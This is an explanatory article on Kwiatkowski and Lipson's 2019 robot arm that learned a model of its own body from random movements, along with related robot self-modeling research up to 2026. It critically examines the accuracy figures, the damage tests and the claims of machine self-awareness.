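# Kwiatkowski and Lipson's self-modeling robot arm and the debate over machine self-awareness

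## Robots' models of their own bodies before 2019

In January 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski, then a doctoral student in computer science at Columbia University, and Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering there, reported that a robot arm had learned a model of its own body from random movements and used the same model for two different tasks. People still argue about the result largely because Lipson placed the arm's ability "on the path to machine self-awareness" in a statement published for the university (Evarts, 2019, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*). Philosophers may well refuse to use the term "self-awareness" for a prediction of where a gripper will end up.

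### How a robot predicts its own movements

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints. Each independent way it can move is one degree of freedom. Most robot joints turn about a single axis, as the human elbow does, so an ordinary arm has as many degrees of freedom as motorised joints. The Columbia arm had four degrees of freedom. The arm of iCub, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a small child, has seven, according to *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020). The working tip of an arm, usually a gripper or a hand, is called its end effector.

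Sensors report the angle of each joint, but they do not report where the end effector is. To get that, the controller has to combine the angles with the lengths of the links, and this calculation is forward kinematics. Take an arm that moves only in a flat plane, with an upper link of length L₁ and a forearm of length L₂. If the shoulder stands at angle θ₁ and the elbow bends by a further θ₂, the tip lies at

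x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

If an arm has links of 30 and 20 centimetres, with the shoulder at zero and the elbow at a right angle, its tip is 30 centimetres out and 20 up. If someone then fits a 25-centimetre forearm without changing the formula, the controller still computes a height of 20 centimetres when the true height is 25. The computed tip position is also off by 5 centimetres in every other posture. Most of the research described below is about this kind of error.

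A self-model is a model that a machine uses to predict what its own body will do when it acts. Written as a function, it is

ŝ = f(s, a)

where s is the current state (the joint angles and the position of the tip, say), a is an action, and ŝ is the predicted next state. Engineers and neuroscientists call such a function a forward model, and Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues (2010), in *Body Schema in Robotics*, define it in nearly these terms. Forward kinematics is the simplest case: the action sets the joint angles, and the function returns the place where the tip will be.

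A planner uses the model f to test actions before the robot moves. It computes the predicted result f(s, a) for each candidate action and picks the action whose result is closest to the goal. For a longer task, it repeats the search from the predicted state until it has a whole sequence of actions. Small errors add up over a long plan because each prediction starts from the previous one. Only the goal depends on the task, so the same f can be used to lift a ball or draw a letter. Roboticists call the model task-agnostic if its data came from movements made without any task in mind.

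How much an error in a robot's self-model matters depends on how the robot carries out its plan. Under open-loop control, the robot executes the whole plan without checking its position, which Kwiatkowski compared to reaching for a glass of water with closed eyes. Under closed-loop control, it corrects for its actual position between steps, so errors in the model do not build up from one step to the next.

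One way to learn f is motor babbling, in which the robot makes random movements and records the starting state, action and resulting state for each. A learning program then adjusts f until its predictions fit the records. The name comes from infant babbling. *Goal-related feedback guides motor exploration and redundancy resolution* traces the idea to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who suggested that babies first move without purpose, learn from this how their bodies work, and only then begin to act towards goals.

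### Hand-built models, simulators and trial and error

For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote a robot's model of itself by hand. An early example is Shakey, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera and touch-sensitive whiskers, which the Artificial Intelligence Center at SRI in California developed from 1966 to 1972. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, describes the central part of its software as a "model" of the world, a store of data that all the other routines could read and change. Programmers also wrote a library of actions such as "PUSH" and "GO TO", specifying when each action applied and how it changed the world. A planning program named STRIPS combined these actions into plans. Rao (2022), in *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body*, describes Shakey as preloaded with a model of itself, which is fair if those rules count, since they specified the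 effects of the vehicle's own actions. Shakey could recover from failed actions and store plans for later use, but the rules about its basic actions stayed as the programmers had written them.

Factory robots work on the same principle with more accurate numbers. The maker measures each link, describes it by two lengths and two angles, and ships the arm with the resulting equations in its controller. This makes the arm very precise in a controlled setting. Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues cite an estimate that programming, much of which consists of building the model, makes up about a third of the cost of an industrial robot system. An engineer has to redo some of this work when parts wear or bend, or when the robot picks up a tool. Automatic calibration helps with small changes. A camera records the position of the arm's tip, and software adjusts the lengths and angles until the equations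 predict that position. The software does not change the layout of the joints, which the engineer has fixed.

A general physics simulator offers more freedom. This software computes how bodies move under gravity, friction and contact, and a robot can practise in it for as long as the computing budget allows. Most robots now learn their first movements this way, according to Columbia Engineering, and Lipson says there that the jump to the real world gets easier as the simulator gets more realistic. Good simulators are hard to make, however, and when the robot's real body changes, the simulated one stays out of date until someone identifies the change and enters it.

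Engineers could also do without a model and let the robot learn each task by trial and error, so that nobody had to describe its body. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, put the number of trials at hundreds or thousands on the physical machine, which is too many when tests are slow or may break something. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, object mainly that ordinary reinforcement learning, the standard method of learning from rewards, fits a single statistical model to both the body and the task, so little of what the robot has learned about itself carries over to a new task. After damage, the robot must relearn every task separately. Preparation can shorten the search. LORIA's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)* describes a six-legged robot that learned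 to keep walking after damage by using a large collection of gaits that an algorithm had assembled beforehand.

Some roboticists doubted that a robot needed a model at all. Rodney Brooks built insect-like walking machines whose sensors drove their motors through layers of simple connections, with no plan or body model. The approach worked well for walking and avoiding obstacles, but it seems unworkable for a jointed arm that has to reach exact positions. Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues, though sympathetic to Brooks's case, knew of no feasible way to control such an arm without some representation of it.

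### The starfish robot of 2006

Lipson first addressed the problem of the changing body thirteen years before the Columbia arm. At Cornell University, he, Josh Bongard and Victor Zykov built a four-legged robot, roughly the shape of a starfish, with eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two sensors for the tilt of the body. Its software had no built-in description of how the limbs were arranged, so it had to work this out from how the body tilted when the motors moved.

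The robot first made one arbitrary movement and recorded the tilt. A search program then produced 15 candidate models of the body, which explained the recording with varying accuracy. Very different bodies could produce the same tilt from a single movement, so the robot needed to move again. To choose the next movement, the program simulated many possible actions on all 15 candidates and picked the one on which their predictions disagreed most, because the result was sure to count against some of them. The robot performed that action, the program revised the candidates using the new data, and the cycle repeated. After 16 physical actions, the program used the most accurate model to search for a sequence of joint movements that would carry the body forward. The robot then executed that sequence on the table.

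Bongard and colleagues compared this with two versions of the software that used random actions, one of which gathered all its data before it began modelling. Each version had 30 runs, with 16 actions and about 250,000 internal simulations per run. The software found the correct layout of limbs in 13 runs when it chose its actions, compared with 7 and 8 for the random versions. A gap of five or six runs in thirty is not strong evidence on its own. The models' average error is firmer evidence. It was 7.3 centimetres with chosen actions and more than 9.6 with random ones, a difference much larger than the variation between runs.

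For walking, the group used a single model, from the run in which the candidate models came closest to agreement. This was a reasonable criterion because the software can measure agreement without knowing the true body, and agreement correlated moderately with accuracy across the 30 runs. The program devised thirty gaits using this model, and the group ran all of them on the real robot. The gaits did not carry the robot as far as predicted, probably because of friction and symmetrical postures from which the body could tip either way, but they moved it forward more consistently than random movements did.

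Then the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The program restarted the cycle from its best existing model, this time keeping the layout it had inferred and varying only the sizes of the limbs. The shortened leg was 9.7 centimetres long. With chosen actions, the program's estimate of that length was wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres with random actions. The program used a corrected model to devise a different gait, and the robot moved forward again, although it had no spare parts, damage sensors or contingency plan for a lost leg.

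Only the first movement the robot made to gather data was random, but later descriptions are sometimes imprecise about this. *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems*, for instance, describes the robot as learning through motor babbling, which is closer to what the two weaker versions did.

The starfish robot also started with a good deal of physics. Each candidate model was a small simulation that, according to Hoffmann, contained a copy of the robot's limbs, motors, sensors and surroundings. The engineers had supplied the laws of motion and told the program that the body had eight limbs lying in a plane. The program had to work out how the limbs were connected and, after the damage, how long they were. In Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?*, Lipson recalled that the group had to give the robot "F = ma and other rules from physics" because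 it lacked the computing power to do otherwise.

The 2006 paper also explains why Bongard and colleagues decided against using a neural network, a program that learns a mapping from examples and has no parts that correspond to legs or joints. Nobody could check such a model by looking at it. Worse, a network trained on tilt readings could predict only tilt, and the robot needed to know how far it would travel. A physics simulator could compute that distance even though no sensor measured it. Without a simulator, the robot must record the quantity its tasks depend on. The 2019 arm did this by recording the position of its own tip.

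### Learned body models in other laboratories

Other groups had also been learning models of robots' bodies from data, often calling them body schemas, a term from neurology for the representation of the body that guides movement. Anthony Dearden and Yiannis Demiris published *Learning forward models for robots* in 2005, a year before the starfish robot. Later work differs most in how much information the engineers gave the robot in advance.

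Micha Hersch and colleagues developed an algorithm that used camera images of a simulated humanoid with 24 degrees of freedom to work out where its joints were and which way they turned. On a real humanoid, the algorithm took two or three minutes to add a stick to its model of the body. It started with the number of joints and how they were connected. In 2009, Jürgen Sturm, Christian Plagemann and Wolfram Burgard went further with software that also worked out the structure of a robot arm. The arm moved randomly in front of a camera, and the software started with a network in which every variable might depend on every other, then deleted the links that the data did not support. *Learning and Acting in Peripersonal Space* points out that the software was still given a fixed list of variables, and visual markers from which the camera could read the position and orientation of each joint.

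By 2018 researchers were also using neural networks to model robots' bodies. Mahoor, MacLennan and McBride (2018), in *Neurally Plausible Model of Robot Reaching Inspired by Infant Motor Babbling*, used a humanoid robot's motor babbling to shape three linked layers of artificial neurons, then planned reaching movements by letting activity spread through them. *Goal-Directed Reasoning and Cooperation in Robots in Shared Workspaces* comes closer to the Columbia method. Its robot moved at random and recorded its joint readings and the matching coordinates of its end effector. A standard neural network learned to get from one to the other, and the software used the result as an internal model of the body to simulate actions and carry them out. In the same year Brandon Amos and colleagues learned a model of a robotic hand, a far more complicated body than a four-jointed arm, although Kwiatkowski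 and colleagues object that Amos's team did not try it on a variety of complex tasks.

Other groups had already used the main components of the 2019 experiment: random movement, a neural network trained on the results, and planning inside the learned model. Kwiatkowski and Lipson's contribution must therefore lie in the combination. They dropped the physics simulator that the starfish robot had depended on, used one learned model for more than one task on a physical arm, and tested whether the model could recover when the arm changed shape. Lipson told Quanta Magazine that roboticists already had tools for learning about the outside world, and that applying them to the robot itself was "actually fairly trivial".

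## The 2019 experiment with the robot arm

The robot arm was a WidowX, a standard off-the-shelf product, according to Discover's *Scientists Gave This Robot Arm a 'Self Image' and Watched it Learn*. Kwiatkowski and Lipson described the experiment in *Task-agnostic self-modeling machines*, published in the journal Science Robotics. Mind Matters' *That Robot Is Not Self-Aware*, a critic's commentary on the press coverage, reproduces the paper's six-step summary of the method. The robot recorded pairs of actions and sensations, and deep learning turned the records into a self-model. The robot then used the model to plan two tasks without further physical trials. Next, the researchers abruptly changed the arm's shape to imitate damage, and the robot adapted the model using new data and resumed its tasks.

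### Collecting the data

The arm first moved at random along about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each, which gave the program roughly 100,000 points to learn from. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Lipson compared this to moving your muscles while watching the tip of your finger: "That's your input and output." The data linked what the motors did to where the end effector went. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021), a later study from the same laboratory, lists the arm's model among those that predict the position of an end effector.

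For a rigid arm like this one, the function is fairly simple. It takes four joint angles and returns three coordinates, and an engineer who has measured the links can write the equations on one page. The 2019 experiment tested whether a program could recover such a function from the arm's movements without being given the measurements.

With only four joints, the arm also needs a manageable amount of data. If 100,000 points covered every combination of joint angles evenly, each joint would take about 18 values, since 18⁴ is a little over 100,000. For a joint that turns through 180 degrees, that is one value roughly every ten degrees, and a neural network can fill in the gaps. With seven joints, the same number of points would allow only about five values per joint, and with twelve joints fewer than three. The real coverage was patchier because the trajectories were random, but the relatively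 small number of combinations is still why Lipson said that the four degrees of freedom "put this within reach".

The sources disagree about whether random movement or computing took up most of the time. Evarts reports that the model reached its final accuracy after less than 35 hours of training, with a "brief" period of babbling followed by about a day of intensive computing. Discover, which quotes from the paper, also reports about 34 hours of training. Lipson, however, told Quanta Magazine that the arm itself was "babbling for 30-odd hours" and that the rest was computation. Recording 100,000 points in 34 hours would mean one every 1.2 seconds, which is a believable pace for a real machine, but "training" may also be a loose word for both stages together, so the sources leave the question open. The answer affects how practical the method is, because a day and a half of random movement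 wears the motors and keeps the arm from doing anything useful, while computing for that long is inexpensive.

### Training the self-model

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. The network starts with arbitrary internal numbers, and the software adjusts them until the predictions fit the records. According to Evarts, the first self-models were quite inaccurate and did not capture how the joints were connected. The finished model agreed with the physical arm to within about four centimetres. Neither Evarts nor Lipson, in his interview, specifies the network's layout, the exact measure of error that training reduced, or whether four centimetres was the average error or an upper limit.

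An error of four centimetres is large for a robot arm. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, measured a median error of 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated conventional model of a real six-jointed arm, and 6.4 millimetres for a model their own software had learned. The comparison is rough because the arms and methods differ.

A better comparison would use the same WidowX. Lipson said the benchmark was the traditional hand-coded model, and the group wanted to see whether a learned model could be "equal or better". Neither the interview nor Evarts's article gives the result. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the four-centimetre error came from imperfect learning and how much from the arm, since play in the gears would make even a perfect model miss.

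### Two tasks with one model

The arm's first task was to pick up small balls from specific places on the ground and drop them into a cup. Its second was to write with a marker, and it wrote the word "hi". It had not practised either task. Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019), in *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots*, point out that on this arm "no task was learned". The robot had learned only a model of its body, which it used to plan each task.

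The arm succeeded at the ball task every time under closed-loop control and in 44 percent of attempts under open-loop control. Evarts's description of both versions as based "entirely on the internal self-model" is confusing, because only the closed-loop version had outside feedback about where the arm really was.

To see why this matters so much, write s for the arm's real state and ŝ for the state that the planner assumes. Let g be what the real arm does and f what the self-model predicts. After the next action a, the gap between reality and prediction is

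g(s, a) − f(ŝ, a) = [g(s, a) − f(s, a)] + [f(s, a) − f(ŝ, a)]

The first bracket is the model's error in predicting the current movement. The second is the error carried over from earlier movements, because the prediction started from the wrong state. If the controller measures the real state before each step, ŝ equals s and the second bracket is zero. Under open-loop control nothing corrects this error, so after ten steps that each miss by one centimetre in the same direction, the tip is about ten centimetres off.

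How far errors built up on the Columbia arm depends on what its commands meant. If a command turned a joint by a certain amount, errors could build up from one move to the next. If a command sent a joint to a fixed angle, each new posture would remove most of the earlier error and the tip would miss by about four centimetres each time, which could still easily be enough to lose a small ball. The arm also had to be accurate twice in each attempt, when grasping the ball and when releasing it over the cup. If the two steps succeeded equally often and independently, each must have worked about 66 percent of the time, since 0.66 × 0.66 is about 0.44.

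Feedback can make up for a fairly poor model. Suppose the ball is 20 centimetres away and every movement falls a fifth short of the distance the model predicts. The first movement stops 4 centimetres short. The controller measures that gap and plans a second movement, which stops 0.8 centimetres short, and a third leaves less than 2 millimetres. The model's predictions need only the right direction and roughly the right distance. The 44 percent is therefore a better guide to the self-model's quality than the 100 percent. Feedback has less to correct when the model is already accurate. On Chen and Tan's real arm, it reduced the median error from 6.2 to 4.3 millimetres.

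Evarts reports both success rates without saying how many attempts were made. Forty-four percent could mean 4 successes in 9 attempts or 44 in 100. A perfect score is weak evidence if there were few attempts, because an arm that fails one time in ten still has about a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

The writing task is harder to assess because none of the accounts includes a score for it. The letters can be legible even if they are in the wrong place on the page, because a model that makes nearly the same error in neighbouring postures shifts the whole word a few centimetres to one side without changing its shape. Errors in height matter more, since a marker held a centimetre above the paper leaves no line, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the arm used feedback as it wrote.

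The arm's ability to write at all, with no new data, is good evidence that the same model can serve more than one task. But the two tasks are similar, since both consist of moving the tip to a series of positions, which is what the model predicts. Neither is much of a test of whether random movements would also teach a robot to push something heavy or throw a ball.

### The deformed part

For the damage test, the researchers replaced one of the arm's standard parts with a 3D-printed piece that made the arm slightly longer and changed the angle of the gripper. The self-model still described the old body, so its predictions were wrong. Lipson said the tip, which should have been within four centimetres of the intended point, was 16 centimetres away.

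The flat arm from the previous section can serve as an illustration (these are not the measurements of the WidowX). Its links are 30 and 20 centimetres long, and its joints stand at 0 and 90 degrees, so the self-model predicts a tip position of (30, 20). Now bend the second link by a further 45 degrees where it meets the elbow. The joint sensors still read 0 and 90, but the link points at 135 degrees, and the tip is really at

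x = 30 + 20 cos 135° ≈ 15.9

y = 20 sin 135° ≈ 14.1

The prediction is wrong by √(14.1² + 5.9²), or about 15.3 centimetres. If the usual error is about four centimetres, a single measurement of the tip is enough to detect a change.

Smaller damage would be harder to notice. A bend of δ degrees in this link moves the tip by 2 × 20 × sin(δ/2) centimetres in any posture. For bends of less than about 11 degrees, the tip moves less than four centimetres, which is too little to distinguish from the model's ordinary error with one measurement, though averaging many measurements might reveal it. The Columbia group tested an easy case, a change that roughly quadrupled the error.

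Detecting damage is also easier than identifying it. In the flat arm, a forearm bent by 45 degrees at the elbow puts the tip in the same places as a straight forearm with an elbow sensor that reads 45 degrees too low, so tip measurements alone cannot distinguish the two faults. The difference doesn't affect planning, because the same correction fixes the predictions in both cases, but a mechanic would need to know which part to replace. Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work in general, saying that it could detect damage but not identify its type.

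To correct the model, the arm had to babble again. Lipson put this second period at only 10 percent of the first, because the software started from the intact model. If he is also right that the first period lasted 30-odd hours, the second took a little over three. The saving is plausible. For the bent flat arm, the horizontal position of the tip is now

x = 30 cos θ₁ + 20 cos(θ₁ + θ₂ + 45°)

and only the 45 degrees are new. A neural network does not store its knowledge as a formula like this, but the old model still resembles the new body far more than a random set of numbers does.

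The arm then resumed the pick-and-place task "with little loss of performance", according to Evarts, who does not give a success rate for the corrected model. An open-loop rate would be the most useful to compare with the original 44 percent, because with feedback even a badly repaired model might have kept a perfect score.

### What "from scratch" left out

Evarts writes that the robot worked out its own form "from scratch", with no prior knowledge of physics, geometry or the behaviour of its motors, and that at first it could not tell whether it was a spider, a snake or an arm. Lipson said that the group started with "absolutely nothing". This is a fair description of the self-model, because nobody entered the lengths of the links or the laws of motion that the starfish robot had needed, but it is misleading about the system as a whole.

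The robot had to locate its own tip. Lipson says only that it "sort of observes" where the tip is, but the damage test suggests that the position was measured from outside the arm. If the software had calculated the position from the joint angles and the maker's equations, fitting a new part would not have changed the calculated position, so the 16-centimetre error could not have appeared. Seven years later, Chen and Tan still used an external camera and a visual marker to locate the tip of their real arm. If an engineer has to set up a tracking system for each robot, learning "from scratch" saves less work than the phrase implies.

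The researchers also chose to record the arm's tip, which suits an arm but would suit a spider-shaped robot less well. They chose the learning method and supplied the planner. They also set the goals, because the 100,000 random movements contained no information about which tasks the arm should perform, such as putting balls in a cup.

Recording only the tip limits what the model can do. The flat arm can reach (30, 20) in two ways, with its elbow at (30, 0) or at about (11.5, 27.7). A model that returns only the tip's position gives the same answer for both, so a planner using it could drive the elbow into a shelf. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to such models, which may be of little use in a crowded workspace because the planner has to consider collisions along the whole arm. People also have to decide in advance which part of the robot will matter for its future tasks, which weakens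 the claim that the model is task-agnostic.

Testing the method on one arm is enough to show that it can work on real hardware, but not how well it would work on more complicated bodies. Kwiatkowski and Lipson acknowledged in October 2019 that the arm was "far less complex" than the simulated walking robots they had gone on to study.

The experiment tested one deformed part, which does not represent damage in general. This damage was relatively easy to model because the printed part was rigid. The same motor movements still put the tip in the same place each time, so a little new data could correct the model. A loose joint would be harder because the same command could lead to different positions, and a model that gives one answer cannot match them all. A dead motor would put some positions out of reach however well the model adapted. A fault in the equipment that tracks the tip might be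 the worst case, because the predictions would disagree with the measurements even though the arm was intact, and retraining would replace a good model with a bad one.

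## Later tests of learned self-models, 2019 to 2026

A search of preprints and the wider web found no repeat of the 2019 arm experiment by anyone outside Columbia. In that experiment, the arm used a network trained on its random movements to pick up balls, and succeeded 100 percent of the time with feedback and 44 percent without. Later researchers changed the body, the sensors or the kind of model. Five of the nine studies described below came from Lipson's laboratory.

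### Learning to walk inside a self-model

In October 2019 Kwiatkowski and Lipson moved from the arm to simulated walking bodies, ranging from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, in the PyBullet physics simulator. Their program took 100,000 random actions and recorded the positions and speeds of the joints and the velocity and tilt of the body before and after each one.

A leg's next position depends on momentum as well as on the latest command, so they used a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps forward. Training reduced the average of three errors. One was the error in reproducing the current state, another the error in predicting the next state, and the last the error over a run of 100 steps:

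L = (1/100) Σ mean((ŝₜ₊ᵢ − sₜ₊ᵢ)²), summed over i = 1 to 100

The 100-step error matters most for planning, where small errors add up.

Kwiatkowski and Lipson then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, to train a policy for walking, which is a rule that picks an action for each state. Training used the self-model instead of the simulator. The policy chose an action, the self-model predicted the next state, and these steps repeated until the episode ended. The finished policy walked when they tested it in PyBullet. They then changed the reward and used the same self-model for jumping, with no new data. Walking and jumping have less in common than the arm's two tasks did, so this is a better test of a task-agnostic model. However, the evidence for jumping is a plot of the body's height and some pictures, with no success rate.

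The researchers defined each task by supplying its true reward function, which was forward speed for walking and upward speed for jumping. "Zero shot" in the paper's title therefore means only that a new task needed no new movement data. The policy still needed up to a million steps of practice inside the model.

The table shows how many times more data ordinary PPO needed to match each result. In each cell, the first number is for the self-model and the second is for model-ensemble TRPO, a rival method that learns its model and policy together, for one task at a time.

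| Data points | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 / 0 | 118 / 18 | 212 / 13 | 526 / 0 |
| 10,000 | 11.1 / 0 | 14.7 / 10 | 21.5 / 10 | 33.9 / 30 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 / 100 | 1.67 / 10 | 5.5 / 100 | 10 / 9 |

The headline saving of up to 500 times comes from the humanoid with very little data. With 100,000 data points, the saving was between 1.5 and 10 times, and the rival method performed much better on three of the four bodies.

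Multiplying each saving by the size of the self-model's training set gives the number of data points PPO needed to match it. For the half-cheetah, PPO needed about 118,000 points to match a self-model trained on 1,000 and only 167,000 to match one trained on 100,000, so a hundred times more data improved the self-model very little. For the humanoid, the number falls from 526,000 to 339,000 when the self-model gets ten times more data, which makes no sense unless the runs varied a great deal. The 500-fold saving is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

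In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked whether self-models help more as bodies become more complex. They trained six simulated bodies with and without a self-model, on 1,000 data points each, and compared the improvement with the number of degrees of freedom. A straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.90, so it accounted for 90 percent of the variation in improvement between bodies. They took this to mean that 90 percent of the improvement comes "purely as a result of the increase in complexity".

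Six bodies are too few to support that conclusion. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for R² would run from about 0.35 to 0.99, and repeating the runs on each body does not add bodies. The bodies also differ in shape, weight and how easily they fall over, any of which could matter more than the joint count. A better experiment would add joints to one body and keep the rest the same. The measure is also a problem because it expresses the benefit as a percentage of what the robot achieves without a self-model, so the figure becomes very large whenever that robot learns almost nothing.

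The paper's one physical test used a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With 6,000 steps of real data, some of it from a motion-capture system, the self-model improved performance by 3,000 percent. That percentage means little because the comparison robot never managed to walk. But the robot with the self-model did walk, which is better evidence for the method than the correlation is.

### From the tip to the whole body

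In 2022 Chen and colleagues changed what the model predicts so that a planner could check the whole arm for collisions. Their function takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and returns the distance from that point to the robot's surface, with a sign that shows whether the point is inside or outside the body. Evaluating it at enough points gives the shape of the whole arm in a pose it has never taken.

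The arm was a WidowX 200, with four joints in use. Five depth cameras recorded it moving at random, and software merged their views into one cloud of surface points for each pose. The team recorded 7,888 poses of the real arm at about eight seconds each, or roughly 17.5 hours in total. They reported that the model's error was about one percent of the workspace.

In simulation, they trained a network from scratch to predict only the position of the tip, as the 2019 arm's model did, and its error was 1.3 centimetres. The error fell to about 0.5 centimetres when they reused the part of the whole-body model that had already learned how the joints move, so learning the whole shape evidently helps a model predict the tip as well.

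A tip-only network trained on 10,000 noise-free poses, a tenth of the 2019 data, had an error of 1.3 centimetres, compared with four centimetres for the 2019 arm. Much of the 2019 error may well have come from the real arm and its tracking, but the networks were probably different, so the comparison cannot settle it.

To plan around an obstacle, the program uses the model to calculate how far points on the obstacle's surface are from the arm, then adds up the distances. A total below a small threshold counts as a collision. This test is crude, because the total can stay above the threshold when one point is inside the arm and many others are far from it. In 100 simulated tasks with a 20-centimetre block in the way, the planner produced 95 paths, and 92 of them reached the target without hitting the block. Chen and colleagues report this as 96.84 percent, which leaves out the five tasks with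 no path, but the rate across all 100 tasks is 92 percent.

The researchers tested damage on the real arm by unplugging a motor, which left its joint at 90 degrees, and, in a separate test, by attaching a 3D-printed stick to the end of the arm. After the prediction error jumped, the program searched for the joint angles that would make the self-model match the arm in front of the cameras. With the motor unplugged, the search kept returning about 90 degrees for that joint, whatever the command. In the stick test, the angles matched the commands, so the remaining explanation was a change in the arm's shape.

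Fifty new poses, less than one percent of the original data, were enough to correct the model after about eight minutes of computing. The 2019 arm needed ten percent. However, the diagnosis was easier than it sounds because the programmers had allowed for only two kinds of fault and never tested both at once.

### Learning from a single camera

For *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera on a stand instead of five calibrated depth cameras. They recorded 12,000 small images of each four-jointed arm and kept 2,000 for testing. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* describes this as "just a short video clip", which understates the work involved, since the camera saved a frame only when the arm had reached the commanded pose.

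The software reduces each image to a silhouette. To predict a silhouette, it follows a line from the camera through each pixel and samples 64 points along it. For each point, the network estimates whether the robot is there and whether the point is visible to the camera. The software combines these estimates to predict the pixel, and training reduces the mismatch with the real silhouette.

A silhouette contains no depth information, but when the base of the arm turns, a fixed camera captures another side of it. Hu, Lin and Lipson say they used the arm's main joints this way to imitate a moving camera. The network that processes the joint angles takes only two of the four, so the software appears to treat the other two as changes of viewpoint. If so, somebody would have to specify where those two joints' axes are, and the claim to need no "kinematic priors" would be too strong.

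One of the arms traced a spiral with its tip and moved around obstacles, but the paper gives no success rates or distances for either task. After the team fitted a bent link, retraining on new images made the predictions match the arm again. Hu, Lin and Lipson again measured this by the mismatch between images, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

A self-model can match the camera's picture very well and still send the gripper to the wrong place. Chen and Tan, at Sun Yat-sen University, compared two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The models' images were almost equally good, 0.55 decibels apart on a standard image-quality score, but one model misplaced the arm's tip by 34.19 millimetres on average and the other by 2.49. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score.

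Chen and Tan replaced the 2019 method more than they extended it. Their model has an explicit axis for each joint, worked out from how the arm's tip moves when only that joint turns, and they have to enter the order in which the joints connect. On a real six-jointed arm, they also ran the test that Lipson had set as the benchmark in 2019, comparing the learned model with a conventional one. With the learned model, they found usable joint angles for 14 of 15 targets, and with the conventional model for 12. But on the 12 targets that could be reached with both, the conventional model was slightly more accurate under open-loop control, with a median error of 4.8 millimetres compared with 6.0 for the learned model.

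In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) mounted a downward-facing camera on a four-legged robot with 12 joints, because the robot could walk out of view of a camera on a stand. Their network takes five successive images and a proposed command, and predicts how far the body will move and turn. About five times a second, the program checks 100 commands at once and picks the best one for the goal.

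In simulation on a rug-like floor, adding images to the commands cut the error in predicting forward walking by about 40 percent. The real robot walked forwards and backwards and turned both ways, and it outscored simpler controllers on a floor pattern that was not in its training. Each method had only three trials.

Hu, Chen and Lipson say the robot needed no prior knowledge of its own form. The network itself needed none, but they trained it in a simulator, with 100,000 steps for each floor texture, and they built the simulated robot from the measured weights of the real robot's parts and the shape of its main body. The 2019 experiment had avoided this kind of work.

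Their damage test relied more on real-world data. After they cut the end of one leg in half, the robot veered to the right. It then moved at random on the real floor for about 30 minutes, which gave 7,000 steps of data. With the model retrained on this data, the robot walked forwards again. The test still relied partly on simulation, because a second network, also trained in simulation, estimated from the images how far the robot had moved.

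### Soft robots at MIT

The best-known work from outside Columbia is the Neural Jacobian Field, from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Columbia and MIT work each have an author named Boyuan Chen, but they are different people. In *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to control robots that have no joint sensors and may not have proper joints, such as a soft hand that moves by air pressure. The 2019 arm's model would not work for such robots because it starts from the joint angles.

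Their network starts from a single image, I. For every point x on the robot, it estimates how that point will move if the command changes slightly:

δx = J(x, I) δu

δu is the change in the command, and δx is the resulting movement of a point on the robot. J is the Jacobian, a table of numbers that gives the effect of each motor or air valve on that point. To move a fingertip to the left, the controller looks for the δu that produces a leftward δx, sends it and takes a new image. It repeats this cycle about 12 times a second.

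Training resembled the Columbia method. Each robot carried out random commands for two to three hours in front of 12 depth cameras, and then needed only a single camera. Li and colleagues tested four machines: the soft hand, a rubbery wrist-like platform, a commercial robot hand with 16 degrees of freedom, and a cheap 3D-printed arm with loose gears. The commercial hand's fingertips ended up within 4 millimetres of their targets. The cheap arm traced a square and the letters "MIT" in the air, although neither was in its training data. Its average error was below 6 millimetres, according to the preprint of the same work, *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

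The group also glued a rod to the wrist-like platform and hung 350 grams of weights on it, which made the platform tilt visibly. Without retraining, the platform still came within 7.3 millimetres of its target. This resilience differed from the 2019 arm's because the model did not change, and constant feedback from the camera made up for its errors.

All these control results are closed-loop, so they can't be compared with the 44 percent the arm achieved without feedback. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* adds that training must start over for each new robot, and that the lack of touch sensing limits the system in tasks with a lot of contact.

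### Telling the robot's own body from another

In every experiment so far, the robot was the only moving body the software had to learn about. When a person is also in view, the software must first determine which body to model. Researchers had worked on this problem well before 2019. *Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which the robot predicts how its own movement will look or feel, and takes a match with what it then senses as evidence that it caused the movement.

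In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), based mainly in Ningbo, Shanghai and Beijing, used a humanoid with 29 joints and a fixed camera about two metres in front of it. An existing program cut out the outlines of the two bodies in each frame. The software received the robot's joint angles and the direction it faced, but no information about which outline was the robot's.

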